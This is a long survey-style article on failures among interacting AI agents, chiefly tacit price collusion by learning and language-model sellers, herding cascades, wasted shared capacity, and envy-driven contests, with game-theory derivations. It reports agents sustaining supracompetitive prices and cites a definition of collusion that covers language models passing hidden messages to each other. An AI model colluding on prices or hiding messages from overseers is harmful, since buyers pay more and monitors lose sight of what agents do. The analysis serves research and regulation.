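# Collusion, envy-driven competition and information cascades among many interacting AI agents

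## The agents, the games and the three outcomes

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in the same environment, where each program's results depend on what the others do. Many of these programs now work for different owners. Sellers use them to set prices, and users of shared computing services use them to reserve capacity. Each program may do its own job well while the group produces a result that no owner or designer intended. Research has concentrated on three such results: prices that stay above the competitive level, rivalry that wastes what the programs are competing for, and copying that spreads a few early choices to the whole group.

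The first outcome is high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market of four firms and had copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, set their prices. Competition would bring the price to 1.33, while a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. The copies saw one another's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions mentioned only the firm's own long-run profit. Within 10 to 15 rounds, they typically settled on one price between 1.75 and 2.25. In 17 of 20 runs, they captured at least 60% of the extra profit that a single owner could have made.

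In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two servers, one with room for six jobs a round and the other with room for two. All 16 picked the larger server. The ten agents whose jobs didn't fit read in a public traffic report that the smaller server had been idle, and all ten moved there. Two jobs ran, and the other eight agents moved back. All 12 groups in the experiment followed this sequence and took four rounds to finish work that a sensible split would have finished in two. When the researchers hid the traffic report, the jobs finished sooner.

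The third case involves no scarce resource. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), asked 720 agents, one after another, to pick four of 48 unfamiliar song titles, read the lyrics and recommend the songs they liked. Each agent saw how many recommendations every song had so far. The researchers ran this with 13 models, and also had agents choose without seeing any counts to measure each song's own appeal. When the list put the most popular songs on top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models.

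### A game in which motives mix

The sellers and the server users face what game theorists call a mixed-motive game: they gain something by cooperating and something by acting against each other. The market model that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) gives a small example in numbers. Two firms sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Suppose each can charge either 1.93, the price that a single owner of both firms would choose, or 1.47. Their demand formula then yields these profits per round, with seller A's profit first:

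| | B charges 1.93 | B charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.93** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **A charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

Both sellers prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, so they have a common interest. But the low price pays A more whatever B does (0.37 against 0.34 if B is high, 0.22 against 0.12 if B is low), and the same holds for B. If they meet only once, both choose the low price. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither seller gains by changing only its own price. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma, and *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) uses this high-price, low-price version to study sellers that learn.

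Repeating the game can make the high price stable. Suppose each seller values a round's profit at 95% of the same profit one round earlier (a discount factor of 0.95), and both charge the high price until someone cuts, then the low price for ever. Staying high earns 0.34 every round, which is worth 0.34 / 0.05 = 6.8 in total. Cutting earns 0.37 once and 0.22 in every later round, which is worth 0.37 + 0.95 × 0.22 / 0.05 = 4.55. Neither seller gains by cutting, so the high price is now part of a Nash equilibrium too. In this two-price game, that holds for any discount factor above about 0.2. A seller free to choose any price can earn more from a cut, making 0.41 at a price of roughly 1.67. This raises the threshold to about 0.4, the figure that Calvano and colleagues report.

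Charging the low price in every round is also an equilibrium. The theory of repeated games therefore permits both outcomes and does not predict which one two learning programs will reach. Proofs about particular learning rules are meant to fill that gap.

The competitive price is the price in the one-meeting equilibrium, 1.47 in the table, and any price above it is supracompetitive. The profit index rescales average profit so that the competitive level (0.22) scores 0 and the single-owner level (0.34) scores 1. An average profit of 0.28 therefore scores 0.5. Economists reserve the word collusion for supracompetitive prices sustained by a threat to punish any seller who cuts its price, as in the example. Collusion is tacit when the sellers never communicate.

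### Agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement learner starts with no information about its market and adjusts its actions according to the rewards they bring. Most pricing simulations use an old and simple kind, the Q-learner. It keeps a table with one number, Q, for every combination of state (the situation it faces) and action. Q estimates the total discounted profit that will follow from taking that action in that state. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the state was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 states and 15 actions in each, so the Q-learner has 3,375 numbers to learn.

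After each round the learner corrects a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + δ × best Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight that new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor. For example, an agent might start with an old value of 1.0, receive a reward of 0.3, and reach a state whose best action has the value 1.2. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new evidence is 0.3 + 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.44, and the new value is 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 1.44 = 1.066. One good round raises the estimate by less than 7%, which is part of why these programs need so many rounds.

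The other part is exploration. A learner that always took the action with the highest number would never learn about the others, so the programmer makes it choose at random some of the time. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, the probability of a random choice starts at 1 and falls as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds. With their main setting, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, it is still about 14% after half a million rounds.

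Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learner's table converges to the right values in a fixed environment, given suitable exploration. The proof does not carry over to two learners in one market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The programs may never settle down, and if they do, they need not be at a Nash equilibrium, so researchers have to check afterwards. The Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) had no memory of past play and so could not punish anyone, yet they often cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports on 1,024 pairs of sellers that did have memory. They reached high prices, and in almost every pair the rival answered a forced price cut with a cut of its own. Although this looked like punishment, in 1,023 of the pairs at least one seller could still have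 earned more by departing from what it had learned. A high price is therefore weak evidence of collusion in the economists' sense, and even visible retaliation is not conclusive.

### Agents that read a history

A language-model agent instead receives a text from a program each round and replies with a text that contains its action. Each of Lee's sellers received a fixed prompt to act as the pricing manager of one of four firms and maximise that firm's cumulative profit over the long run. The prompt also gave the unit cost of 1.00, the allowed price range of 0 to 5, and the fact that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. Below it came a table of the last 20 rounds, with all four prices and the seller's own sales and profit, plus a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each that the model had written for itself the round before. The prompt did not give the demand formula or mention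 rivals' strategies.

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same from round 1 to round 200. Only the text it reads changes, either growing each round or dropping old entries as new ones are added. "Learning" in these experiments usually means that the model reads a record of what happened and responds to it.

This affects what the experiments can show. The agents have habits before they see any history. In Lee's market, Claude sellers opened at 2.50 and sellers running Google's Gemini at 3.00, in all 220 cases for each model. The agents also settle within dozens of rounds, while Q-learners need hundreds of thousands. The experimenter also controls what the agents can learn from, since they can respond only to what the text contains. In the crowded-bar experiments of *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), the agents were told the number of players,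 the bar's capacity and the attendance for the last five to ten rounds, but not that the other guests were language models too.

Identical models also tend to act alike because, as Ezaki and colleagues point out, two copies given the same text have the same probabilities of choosing each action. This may help sellers find a common price, but it is a handicap when the agents should choose different actions.

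Some designs fall between the two kinds. Johnson, in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), let seven small language models compete for a shared channel, such as a wireless link used by several medical devices in a hospital ward. The weights stayed fixed, but in some versions each agent also had a number between 0 and 1 that adapted with experience and governed how far the agent followed its model's forecast of demand or did the opposite. The song recommenders are even less like typical learners. Each acts once and never sees the result, so any learning takes place in the running counts.

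### Three ways to go wrong

When sellers keep prices high, the agents succeed at what their owners asked, and buyers pay the higher prices. The server users harm each other, because capacity goes unused and jobs wait, and no third party gains. This kind of failure can be missed in individual scores. In Johnson's experiment, when the channel had room for only one of the seven agents, it overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet in the most elaborate version the agents that followed their forecasts "won" 84% of the time. The scoring rule counted holding back from an overloaded channel as a win, so most of those wins must have come from holding back. Rivalry can be worse if agents care about their rank, for instance if they are envious in the technical sense that an agent's utility falls when another has more.

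The agents recommending songs had nothing to gain or lose, and conflicting goals played no part. But because their 720 recommendations influenced one another, they provide less information about the songs than 720 independent ones would. In the extreme case, an information cascade, agents follow earlier choices regardless of their own information, so later choices add nothing new. If agents copy mainly those who already resemble them, the group may instead split into opposed camps.

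Crowding occurs in both of the last two outcomes, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. The server users also crowded, but they read an accurate traffic report and were moving away from where the others had just been. The damage came from 16 agents responding to that report in the same way. A crowd around one song does not in itself harm the listeners, and it matters only if someone treats the count as a measure of quality.

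*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a broad classification of failures, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to reach it. In the paper's example, two driving models, one trained on American and one on Indian rules for making way, failed to clear a path for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations. Conflict is any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be improved for some agents without making the others worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, a broader definition than the one economists use because it also includes language models that pass each other hidden messages.

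High prices among sellers' agents count as collusion, or at least as suspected collusion. The server case is conflict because each agent pursued only its own job, and a better split would have served some sooner and none later. These labels involve a judgement about whose interests matter. In the payoff table, the low-price cell is a conflict for the sellers, who would both be better off if they left it together, but buyers want two sellers so that prices end up there.

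The song cascade belongs with what Hammond and colleagues call risk factors and does not fit any of the three failure modes well. Risk factors are mechanisms that operate largely independently of the agents' goals. Of the seven that Hammond and colleagues list, network effects and destabilising dynamics apply directly. Network effects include errors that spread and failures that similar agents share, and destabilising dynamics include feedback loops.

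### How many agents count as many

"Large" has no common meaning in this research. Pricing studies mostly have two sellers, sometimes three or four; Lee chose four so that one market could hold four different models. The numbers are small partly because the Q-learner's table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. Studies of shared resources use three or four agents (Mori and Johnson), seven with some checks at 11 and 15 (Johnson), or 16 (Ezaki and colleagues). Cascade studies use hundreds or thousands, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites a social simulation with 10,000.

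A study's total number of agents can overstate how many of them interacted. Hashemi and colleagues ran 168,480 agents, but in 221 separate worlds, and the agents that saw others' choices were all in worlds of 720 or fewer. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue that a large population should count as a society only if its members keep interacting over time. A queue of agents that each act once would not meet that condition.

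Adding agents also has a different effect in each setting. In a market, it makes cutting prices more tempting. With two sellers at the single-owner price, the best cut raises a seller's profit for one round by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.41. In Lee's market of four, a cut to 1.50 raises it from 0.20 to 0.34. On a shared channel, the number of agents matters mainly relative to capacity. Johnson found that adaptive, varied agents overloaded the channel more than simple random ones when it had room for less than about half of them, and less when it had room for more. In a cascade, extra agents make the sequence longer, which gives an early mistake more time to spread but also more time to be corrected.

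## Theory: when learning sellers settle above the competitive price

The temptation to cut a price grows with the number of sellers, and a market for identical goods is the easiest place to see how fast. Suppose n sellers have the same costs and every buyer goes to the cheapest, with ties split equally. Let M be the profit a single owner could earn in a round. If all n sellers charge the price a single owner would choose, each earns M/n per round. A seller that charges one cent less takes nearly all of M, but only for one round if the others respond by charging cost forever after.

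With a discount factor of δ, keeping the high price is worth (M/n) / (1 − δ) and cutting it is worth M. Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Economists have long treated this as a reason to worry less about collusion in markets with many sellers. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

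The threshold hardly matters for software, though, because frequent repricing brings the discount factor per round close to 1. A seller that discounts profits by 10% a year and reprices every hour has a discount factor of 1.1^(−1/8760), or about 0.99999, which satisfies the condition for up to 92,000 sellers. With daily repricing, the limit would still be about 3,800.

So impatience will almost never rule out collusion among pricing programs. But, as in the two-price game, competing in every round remains an equilibrium, so programs that meet the condition won't necessarily collude. More generally, by the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

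### What gets harder in a large group

The calculation assumes that rivals retaliate one round after a price cut. If they take k rounds, the seller who cut its price collects M for k rounds, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n. With hourly repricing and a 10% annual discount rate, two sellers could tolerate a delay of seven years, ten sellers a little over a year, and a hundred sellers about 38 days. These limits are generous, so slow retaliation is a less serious problem than a group that never detects the cut.

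*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) studies players who see only a noisy summary of what the group did, such as a rough count of how many chose each action. In a large enough group, one player's action barely changes the odds of any particular summary, so the others' reaction cannot depend much on it. As a result, every equilibrium of the repeated game stays close to a one-round equilibrium in every round. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) considers an infinite population that observes only the proportions choosing each action. In its example, everyone earns 2 per round by cooperating, but a lone defector earns 3 and goes unpunished because the proportions do not change.

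The theorem fits markets with private discounts, or sellers that observe only their own sales, better than it fits online sellers whose programs can read every rival's posted price. Such a program can identify exactly which rival cut its price, and tracking a hundred rivals is not much harder than tracking two.

When players change partners, the victim of a defection may never meet the culprit again. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can still sustain cooperation, even if its members know only their own experience, and Glenn Ellison developed the idea in 1994. Their results cover finite populations that play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. One defection therefore spreads until it comes back to the player that started it, and this prospect keeps everyone cooperating.

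The infection can at most double each round, so it needs at least ten rounds to reach 1,000 players and twenty to reach a million, but patient players would still care about a loss that far off. A worse weakness is that a single faulty program that always defects sets off the same collapse. If each program has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that a group has no faulty programs is 90% for a group of ten but less than 1% for a group of 500. Theorists have since proved that when the number of such players is uncertain in this way, no strategy sustains cooperation in a large anonymous group, however patient the other players are.

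### Two kinds of regret

To predict which equilibrium learning leads to, theorists must assume something about how the programs learn. They often assume that the programs are no-regret learners, meaning that their regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever their rivals do. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews two versions of regret. External regret is the extra profit a seller would have made by charging the best single price in every round, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Swap regret is the extra profit it would have made by replacing each price it used with whichever price would have earned the most in those same rounds.

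An example shows the difference between external regret and swap regret. Two sellers with no costs compete for one sale per round. Over 100 rounds they always charge the same price: 1.00 in 25 rounds, 0.50 in another 25 and 0.25 in the other 50. Each seller gets half the sales at each price and earns 25 in total. A constant price of 0.99 would have won only the 25 rounds priced at 1.00 and earned 24.75, while 0.49 would have earned 24.50 and 0.24 would have earned 24. No single price earns more than 25, so neither seller has external regret. But both have a lot of swap regret, because either could have raised its income in the 1.00 rounds from 12.50 to 24.75 by charging 0.99 instead.

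Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, worked out what this means for prices in a market where the cheapest seller takes everything and prices move in fixed steps. If neither seller has swap regret, they cannot both go on charging 1.00, because 0.99 would have been better on those occasions. Once 1.00 has gone, the same reasoning removes 0.99, and so on down until each seller earns at most one price step per unit of demand. External regret puts no such pressure on individual prices, so a pattern like the one in the example can last. Their theorems for sellers with equal costs are:

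| Number of sellers | Type of learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both have no external regret | High prices are possible |
| 2 | One has no external regret, one has no swap regret | High prices are possible for some demand |
| 2 | Both have no swap regret | Each earns at most one price step |
| 3 or more | At least two have no swap regret | Each earns at most one price step |
| Any number | All have no external regret | The highest possible total profit falls exponentially with the number of sellers |

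The results in the first two rows show only that some pair of learners with those properties keeps prices high, and an off-the-shelf pair may not.

A short calculation gives the last row in a simple case with constant demand, no costs, a top price of 1 and very small price steps. Because costs are equal, we can assume without loss of generality that all n sellers always charge the same price. If each earns U per round on average, the average price is nU. A seller has no external regret if no fixed price would have earned it more than U. A fixed price p would have won the sale whenever the common price was above p, so Pr(price > p) can be at most U/p. This limits the average price nU to U(1 + ln(1/U)), which means U is at most e^(1−n). The sellers' combined profit is therefore at most 74% of the single owner's profit with two sellers, 41% with three, 20% with four and 9% with five.

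The number of sellers is therefore decisive when they merely avoid external regret, although it made almost no difference when they were patient and could make threats. This fits a 2010 result, cited in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), that the market price tends to the competitive price as the number of no-regret sellers increases.

All these guarantees hold in the long run, which can be very long. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a two-seller market of this kind and ran each pairing for ten million rounds. In 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, prices ended in the competitive region. UCB always picks the price that it estimates could plausibly earn the most. Two UCB learners stayed close to the highest price allowed. Pairs settled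 within 10,000 rounds when both learners could work out what every price would have earned, but took a median of 600,000 rounds, or 68 years of hourly repricing, when neither could.

### Dropping bad prices, and looking ahead

A weaker condition than avoiding swap regret is enough to prevent collusion. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) consider learners that almost never choose an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. These include every no-swap-regret learner and many textbook algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far.

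Nisan and Zerah's main theorem shows that in any finite game, with any number of players, domination-avoiding learners stop playing every action that repeated elimination removes. In a pricing game, this starts with the highest available price. If it is well above the competitive price, some lower price earns more whatever the rival does, so both sellers drop it. They then drop the next highest price for the same reason, and so on. They also drop very low prices, until only prices within two steps of the competitive price remain. Nisan and Zerah prove this pricing result for two identical sellers, with the same form of demand as in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues. They also prove that, under this form of demand, two sellers with no external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices if buyers cannot leave the market.

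Q-learners, which did reach high prices in those simulations, fall outside the class. Nisan and Zerah attribute this to foresight. A Q-learner can pass up an immediately profitable price cut if it has learned that low profits follow. Memory doesn't explain the difference, because a domination-avoiding learner that keeps a separate record for each past situation still belongs to the class.

When learners look ahead, almost any outcome is again possible in theory. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a folk theorem for learning with any finite number of players. If the players are patient and remember enough rounds, some equilibrium comes as close as desired to any payoffs that give each player more than the others can hold them down to. Q-learners whose tables start close enough to that equilibrium stay with it with high probability.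 A similar result holds for a family of methods that includes gradient learning, which gradually shifts a strategy towards whatever has been more profitable. The Q-learning theorem covers only learners that start near the equilibrium, so it does not establish where learners that start from scratch will end up. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) partly addresses this by proving that n Q-learning sellers with separate tables, all starting at zero, can lock in at any price on the list, competitive or not.

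Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyze two sellers that remember one round and share a single Q-table. Both start by always charging the low price and overestimate what the high price would earn. Repeated low prices reduce their estimate for staying low until both try the high price. At first they cut the price again immediately, but this lowers their estimate for cutting, and eventually they keep the price high. By then they have learned to charge the high price if both charged the same price in the last round, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one round before returning to the high one. This punishment makes cutting unprofitable for patient sellers, so the result is collusion in the strict sense. However, sharing a Q-table makes this outcome much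 easier to reach, and rival firms would not normally share one.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, come closest to a general prediction, for any finite number of players. In their model, players test their beliefs about one another against what they observe. They sometimes explore by abandoning a belief that passes the test, and they do this more often when they expect to earn less. Outcomes that leave someone badly off therefore break up soonest, and in the long run play spends nearly all its time where the worst-off player does as well as possible. When firms compete by choosing quantities, every firm then earns more than the competitive profit, provided they are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately. The proof takes the limit as exploration becomes vanishingly rare, so reaching such an outcome could take a very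 long time. The result also depends on players exploring more when they expect low profits, which an ordinary Q-learner does not do.

### High prices without a threat

None of this explains why learners without memory also cooperate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza trace these learners' high prices to an error that both learners make at about the same time, and call this spontaneous coupling.

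In their simplest market, two sellers without costs each choose a price of either 0.50 or 2.00. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each learner keeps one estimate per price, counts only current profit, and updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged.

Both sellers start at 2.00 and correctly estimate that this price earns them about 1 each. Occasionally one of them tries 0.50 at random and earns 1.25, which raises its estimate for the low price. When that estimate passes 1, the seller switches. Its rival now earns nothing at 2.00 and soon switches too. With both at 0.50, their estimates for the low price fall towards 0.625. Their estimates for the high price still mostly reflect the time when both charged it, because they now rarely do. The high price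 soon looks better again and both return to it. Neither seller learns how little the high price earns against a rival that stays low, because both go back up at about the same time.

The coupling theorem covers two identical learners with the same starting estimates in a prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza also analyse a game in which two players can each put two dollars into a pool that grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. Learners can keep cooperating only if their exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). For g = 1.8 the limit is 67%, whereas studies of Q-learning in games typically use 10% or less. Learners below the limit that keep cooperating do so at least half the time, but not always.

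A simple cure is to update the estimate for every price in every round, using what that price would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner of this kind finds its dominant action, if it has one, against any number of opponents. With two sellers, a cost of 2 and 100 possible prices, such learners can end up only at one of the two equilibrium prices, 2.03 or 2.13.

The two-price market also shows that sellers can escape Nisan and Zerah's result without foresight. These sellers ignore the future completely and still keep returning to a price that is worse for them whatever the rival does. This is possible because they never see what the other price would have earned.

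Papers disagree on whether coupling lasts. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion: Sure to Fail, Slow to Fall* (2024) attributes the high prices to estimates that drift like a random walk, and treats them as a short-run effect. *The Illusion of Collusion* studies two sellers that do not know they have a rival, and finds that the answer depends on the algorithm. The outcome turns on how often their prices match. Suppose the sellers in the two-price market match in a share s of rounds, whichever price they charge. The high price then earns s on average and the low price earns 0.625s + 1.25(1 − s), so the high price looks better once s is above 77%. Identical learners with no randomness match every time and always settle on the high price. Learners that keep randomising independently never settle there in the long run, and learners whose randomness fades sometimes do.

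Banchio and Mantegazza's learners also keep randomising, yet they cooperate. This may be because the sellers in *The Illusion of Collusion* average over their whole history, while a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives older results less and less weight. If so, whether prices stay high depends on a minor programming choice.

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, describe a mechanism in which high prices come and go. Their two sellers also care only about current profit, but each uses least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, to estimate how the rival's price responds to its own. Suppose each seller has no costs and sells a quantity equal to 10 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price. The competitive price is then 3.33, and the price that maximises joint profit is 5. A seller will charge 3.33 if it expects the rival to stay at 3.33, but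 5 if it believes the rival will match any price it sets.

Small independent shocks continually move both prices. Each seller usually estimates, correctly, that the other's response to its price is close to zero. Occasionally the shocks move together by chance, and each seller begins to infer that the other is following it. Both raise their prices, which seems to confirm the inference, and prices climb quickly to near 5. There the joint movement stops, the shocks are independent again, and the estimates and prices fall back in what looks like a price war, although neither seller is punishing the other.

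Cho and Williams prove that the competitive price is the only stable resting point, so averages over the very long run would not show these episodes. Their proof is for two sellers, and they note that the episodes vanish as the number of firms increases, presumably because more shocks would have to coincide. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) cites two related results on sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. Such sellers reach the competitive equilibrium when they have partial feedback on prices, but if their experiments are correlated, they end up acting as though rivals respond to them.

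### Whether to call it collusion

Cho and Williams deny that their sellers collude. Like the economist Joseph Harrington, they count high prices as collusion only if a punishment scheme supports them, and their sellers have no agreement, no concern for the future and no way to carry out such a scheme. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* extends the argument to sellers that do retaliate, whose prices stay high because they never try the price cuts that would raise their profits. A remedy that stops sellers from punishing one another will therefore do little if punishment was not keeping the price up.

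Banchio and Mantegazza disagree and call coupling a form of collusion, because its results are indistinguishable from those of a market in which sellers observe one another imperfectly and punish suspected price cuts. But this is mainly an argument about detection, and someone with access to the programs could tell the two apart, for example by checking whether the sellers have any memory. Perhaps a better argument is that the owners choose the software. An owner who knows that a certain learner tends to keep prices high can adopt it for that reason, without needing to threaten other sellers.

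The other argument for using the word "collusion" is that buyers pay the same high price whatever produced it. In a later version of their report, Ivaldi and colleagues define tacit collusion as the ability to coordinate, without explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at consumers' expense. This definition does not mention punishment, but it does require coordination. A definition based on harm alone would be too broad, because it would include Hartline's example of an ignorant seller that posts a high price and leaves its customers worse off without coordinating with anyone.

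Defining collusion by punishment seems better, because it identifies a particular mechanism. But that definition is a poor guide to whether anyone should intervene, since coupled learners can cost buyers as much as a cartel. Hartline avoids this problem by instead defining a seller as competitive if its swap regret vanishes. Sellers that punish and sellers that are only coupled can both fail this test. Each seller can meet the standard on its own, and a regulator can check it from prices and sales without seeing the code.

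The test is weaker when the regulator does not know the seller's costs, because a high price may look competitive for a seller with higher costs. Hartline reports simulated Q-learners that passed for this reason. Maiti and colleagues prove that prices can stay high in a two-seller market if only one seller meets the standard, but that in a larger market any two compliant sellers are enough to bring prices down.

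## Theory: what happens when agents care about doing better than others

The sellers in these proofs care only about their own profit. But an owner may reward a program for its rank, which gives it a reason to harm rivals even if that lowers its own profit. Later experiments also measure envy in language models that nobody rewarded for rank. Whether such preferences do harm depends on who receives what the rivals give up.

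The usual starting point is a formula from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people in laboratory games turn down money to avoid an unequal split. An agent's utility is

U = own payoff − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

An agent's average shortfall is the sum of the gaps between its earnings and those of each better-paid agent, divided by n − 1, the number of other agents. Its average lead is calculated the same way from the agents that earn less. The α and β here are unrelated to the ones in Q-learning. If an agent earns 10 while three others earn 16, 10 and 4, both averages are 2, and with α = 1 and β = 0.5 its utility is 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

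*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) later applied this formula to reinforcement learners, treating α as a simple model of envy and β as one of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than α. An agent with β = 0.5 that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the agent behind. α has no upper limit, and an agent with α = 4 would give up a dollar to make a richer rival lose 1.25 dollars.

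### Envy, spite and ordinary competition

An envious agent minds only those who earn more than it does, while a spiteful agent gains from any rival's loss, even when it is already ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people like being ahead (β < 0), but leave them out because they hardly affect the games in the paper. Agents that like being ahead matter more in the examples below.

A simple spiteful objective is an agent's own payoff minus w times its rivals' average payoff. At w = 0, the agent is simply selfish. At w = 1, it cares only about relative payoff and will accept any loss that makes its rivals lose more on average. For w between 0 and 1, it makes the same choices as an agent with α = w/(1 − w) and β = −w/(1 − w). For example, w = 0.5 is equivalent to an envy of 1 and an equally strong liking for being ahead.

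Two offers distinguish these preferences. Suppose one agent earns 10 and the other 14. The first offer lets an agent give up 1 to reduce its rival's payoff by 3. The second gives the agent 1 and its rival 1.5.

| What the agent maximises | Pays to harm a rival when behind | Pays to harm a rival when ahead | Accepts 1 if the rival gets 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | No | No | Yes |
| Own payoff with envy (α = 1, β = 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
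| Own payoff minus half the rival's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own payoff minus the rival's | Yes | Yes | No |

Fierce competition requires none of these preferences. Bidders for a contract try to beat each other because only one of them can have it, and each may be happy for the others to do well elsewhere. Outbidding or undercutting a rival is therefore not by itself evidence of envy. Better evidence would be an agent that pays to harm a rival and gains nothing else by it.

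### The same preference in a market and in a contest

Consider a market in which n firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit. Let A be the demand intercept (the price at which buyers would stop buying) minus the cost of a unit. If total output is Q, a firm producing q earns q(A − Q). An extra unit brings in A − Q but lowers the price of everything the firm already sells, which costs it q. It also lowers each rival's profit by that rival's output, which a firm with w above 0 counts as a gain. The firm therefore stops expanding when

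A − Q − q + w × (rivals' average output) = 0

With identical firms, each produces A/(n + 1 − w) and earns A²(1 − w)/(n + 1 − w)². For two firms and A = 12:

| w | Output per firm | Price minus cost | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 46.08 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

Buyers' surplus is the value of the goods to buyers minus what they pay. Moving from w = 0 to w = 0.5 costs the two sellers a total of 8.96 and raises buyers' surplus by 14.08. So far, "competitive price" has meant the price at w = 0. At w = 1, the price falls further, to cost. Economists call this the price-taking or Walrasian outcome, because firms would also reach it if each ignored its own influence on the price.

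Envy without a liking for being ahead has a weaker effect. With α = 1 and no guilt, any common output from 4 to 4.8 is an equilibrium. At 4.8, a firm could raise its profit by producing less, but it would fall behind its rival. At 4, neither firm is behind, so envy gives neither a reason to expand. Guilt can lower output instead. If both firms have α = β = 0.5, the equilibrium outputs run from 3 to 4.5, and 3 each is what a single owner of both firms would choose. A firm at 3 passes up a profitable expansion because it would then earn more than its rival, so guilt can keep the price high without any threat of punishment.

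Now let the same agents compete for a prize V. Each chooses an effort, its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and nobody gets any effort back. Selfish agents together spend V(n − 1)/n. An agent with weight w also values keeping the prize from its rivals, whose average payoff falls by V/(n − 1) when it wins. It acts as though the prize were V(1 + w/(n − 1)), so total effort rises to

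V(n − 1 + w)/n

Two agents competing for a prize of 100 spend a total of 50 at w = 0, 75 at w = 0.5 and 100, the whole prize, at w = 1. In the market, the profit that sellers gave up went to buyers as lower prices, but here nobody benefits from the extra spending unless the effort is useful in itself, as research might be. This is a destructive race, in which each agent's extra effort is rational for that agent but leaves the group worse off.

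### Comparing with the average or with the leader

In absolute terms, these effects shrink as the group grows. With w = 0.5, relative concerns lower the price by 1.6 when there are two sellers but by only 0.52 when there are ten. In the contest, they add 25 to total effort with two agents and 5 with ten. Larger groups of selfish agents already compete away most of the profit, so less is left to lose. But in a market of ten, relative concerns still remove about half of the remaining margin.

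The result for the contest also depends on agents comparing themselves with the average. Suppose instead that after the draw each agent subtracts w times the payoff of its highest-earning rival from its own payoff. A loser now compares itself with the winner, who holds the whole prize, however many other losers there are. Winning is therefore worth V(1 + w), and total effort becomes V(1 + w)(n − 1)/n.

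| | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Market, price minus cost: w = 0 | 4 | 1.09 |
| Market, price minus cost: w = 0.5, compared with average or leader | 2.4 | 0.57 |
| Contest for 100, total effort: w = 0 | 50 | 90 |
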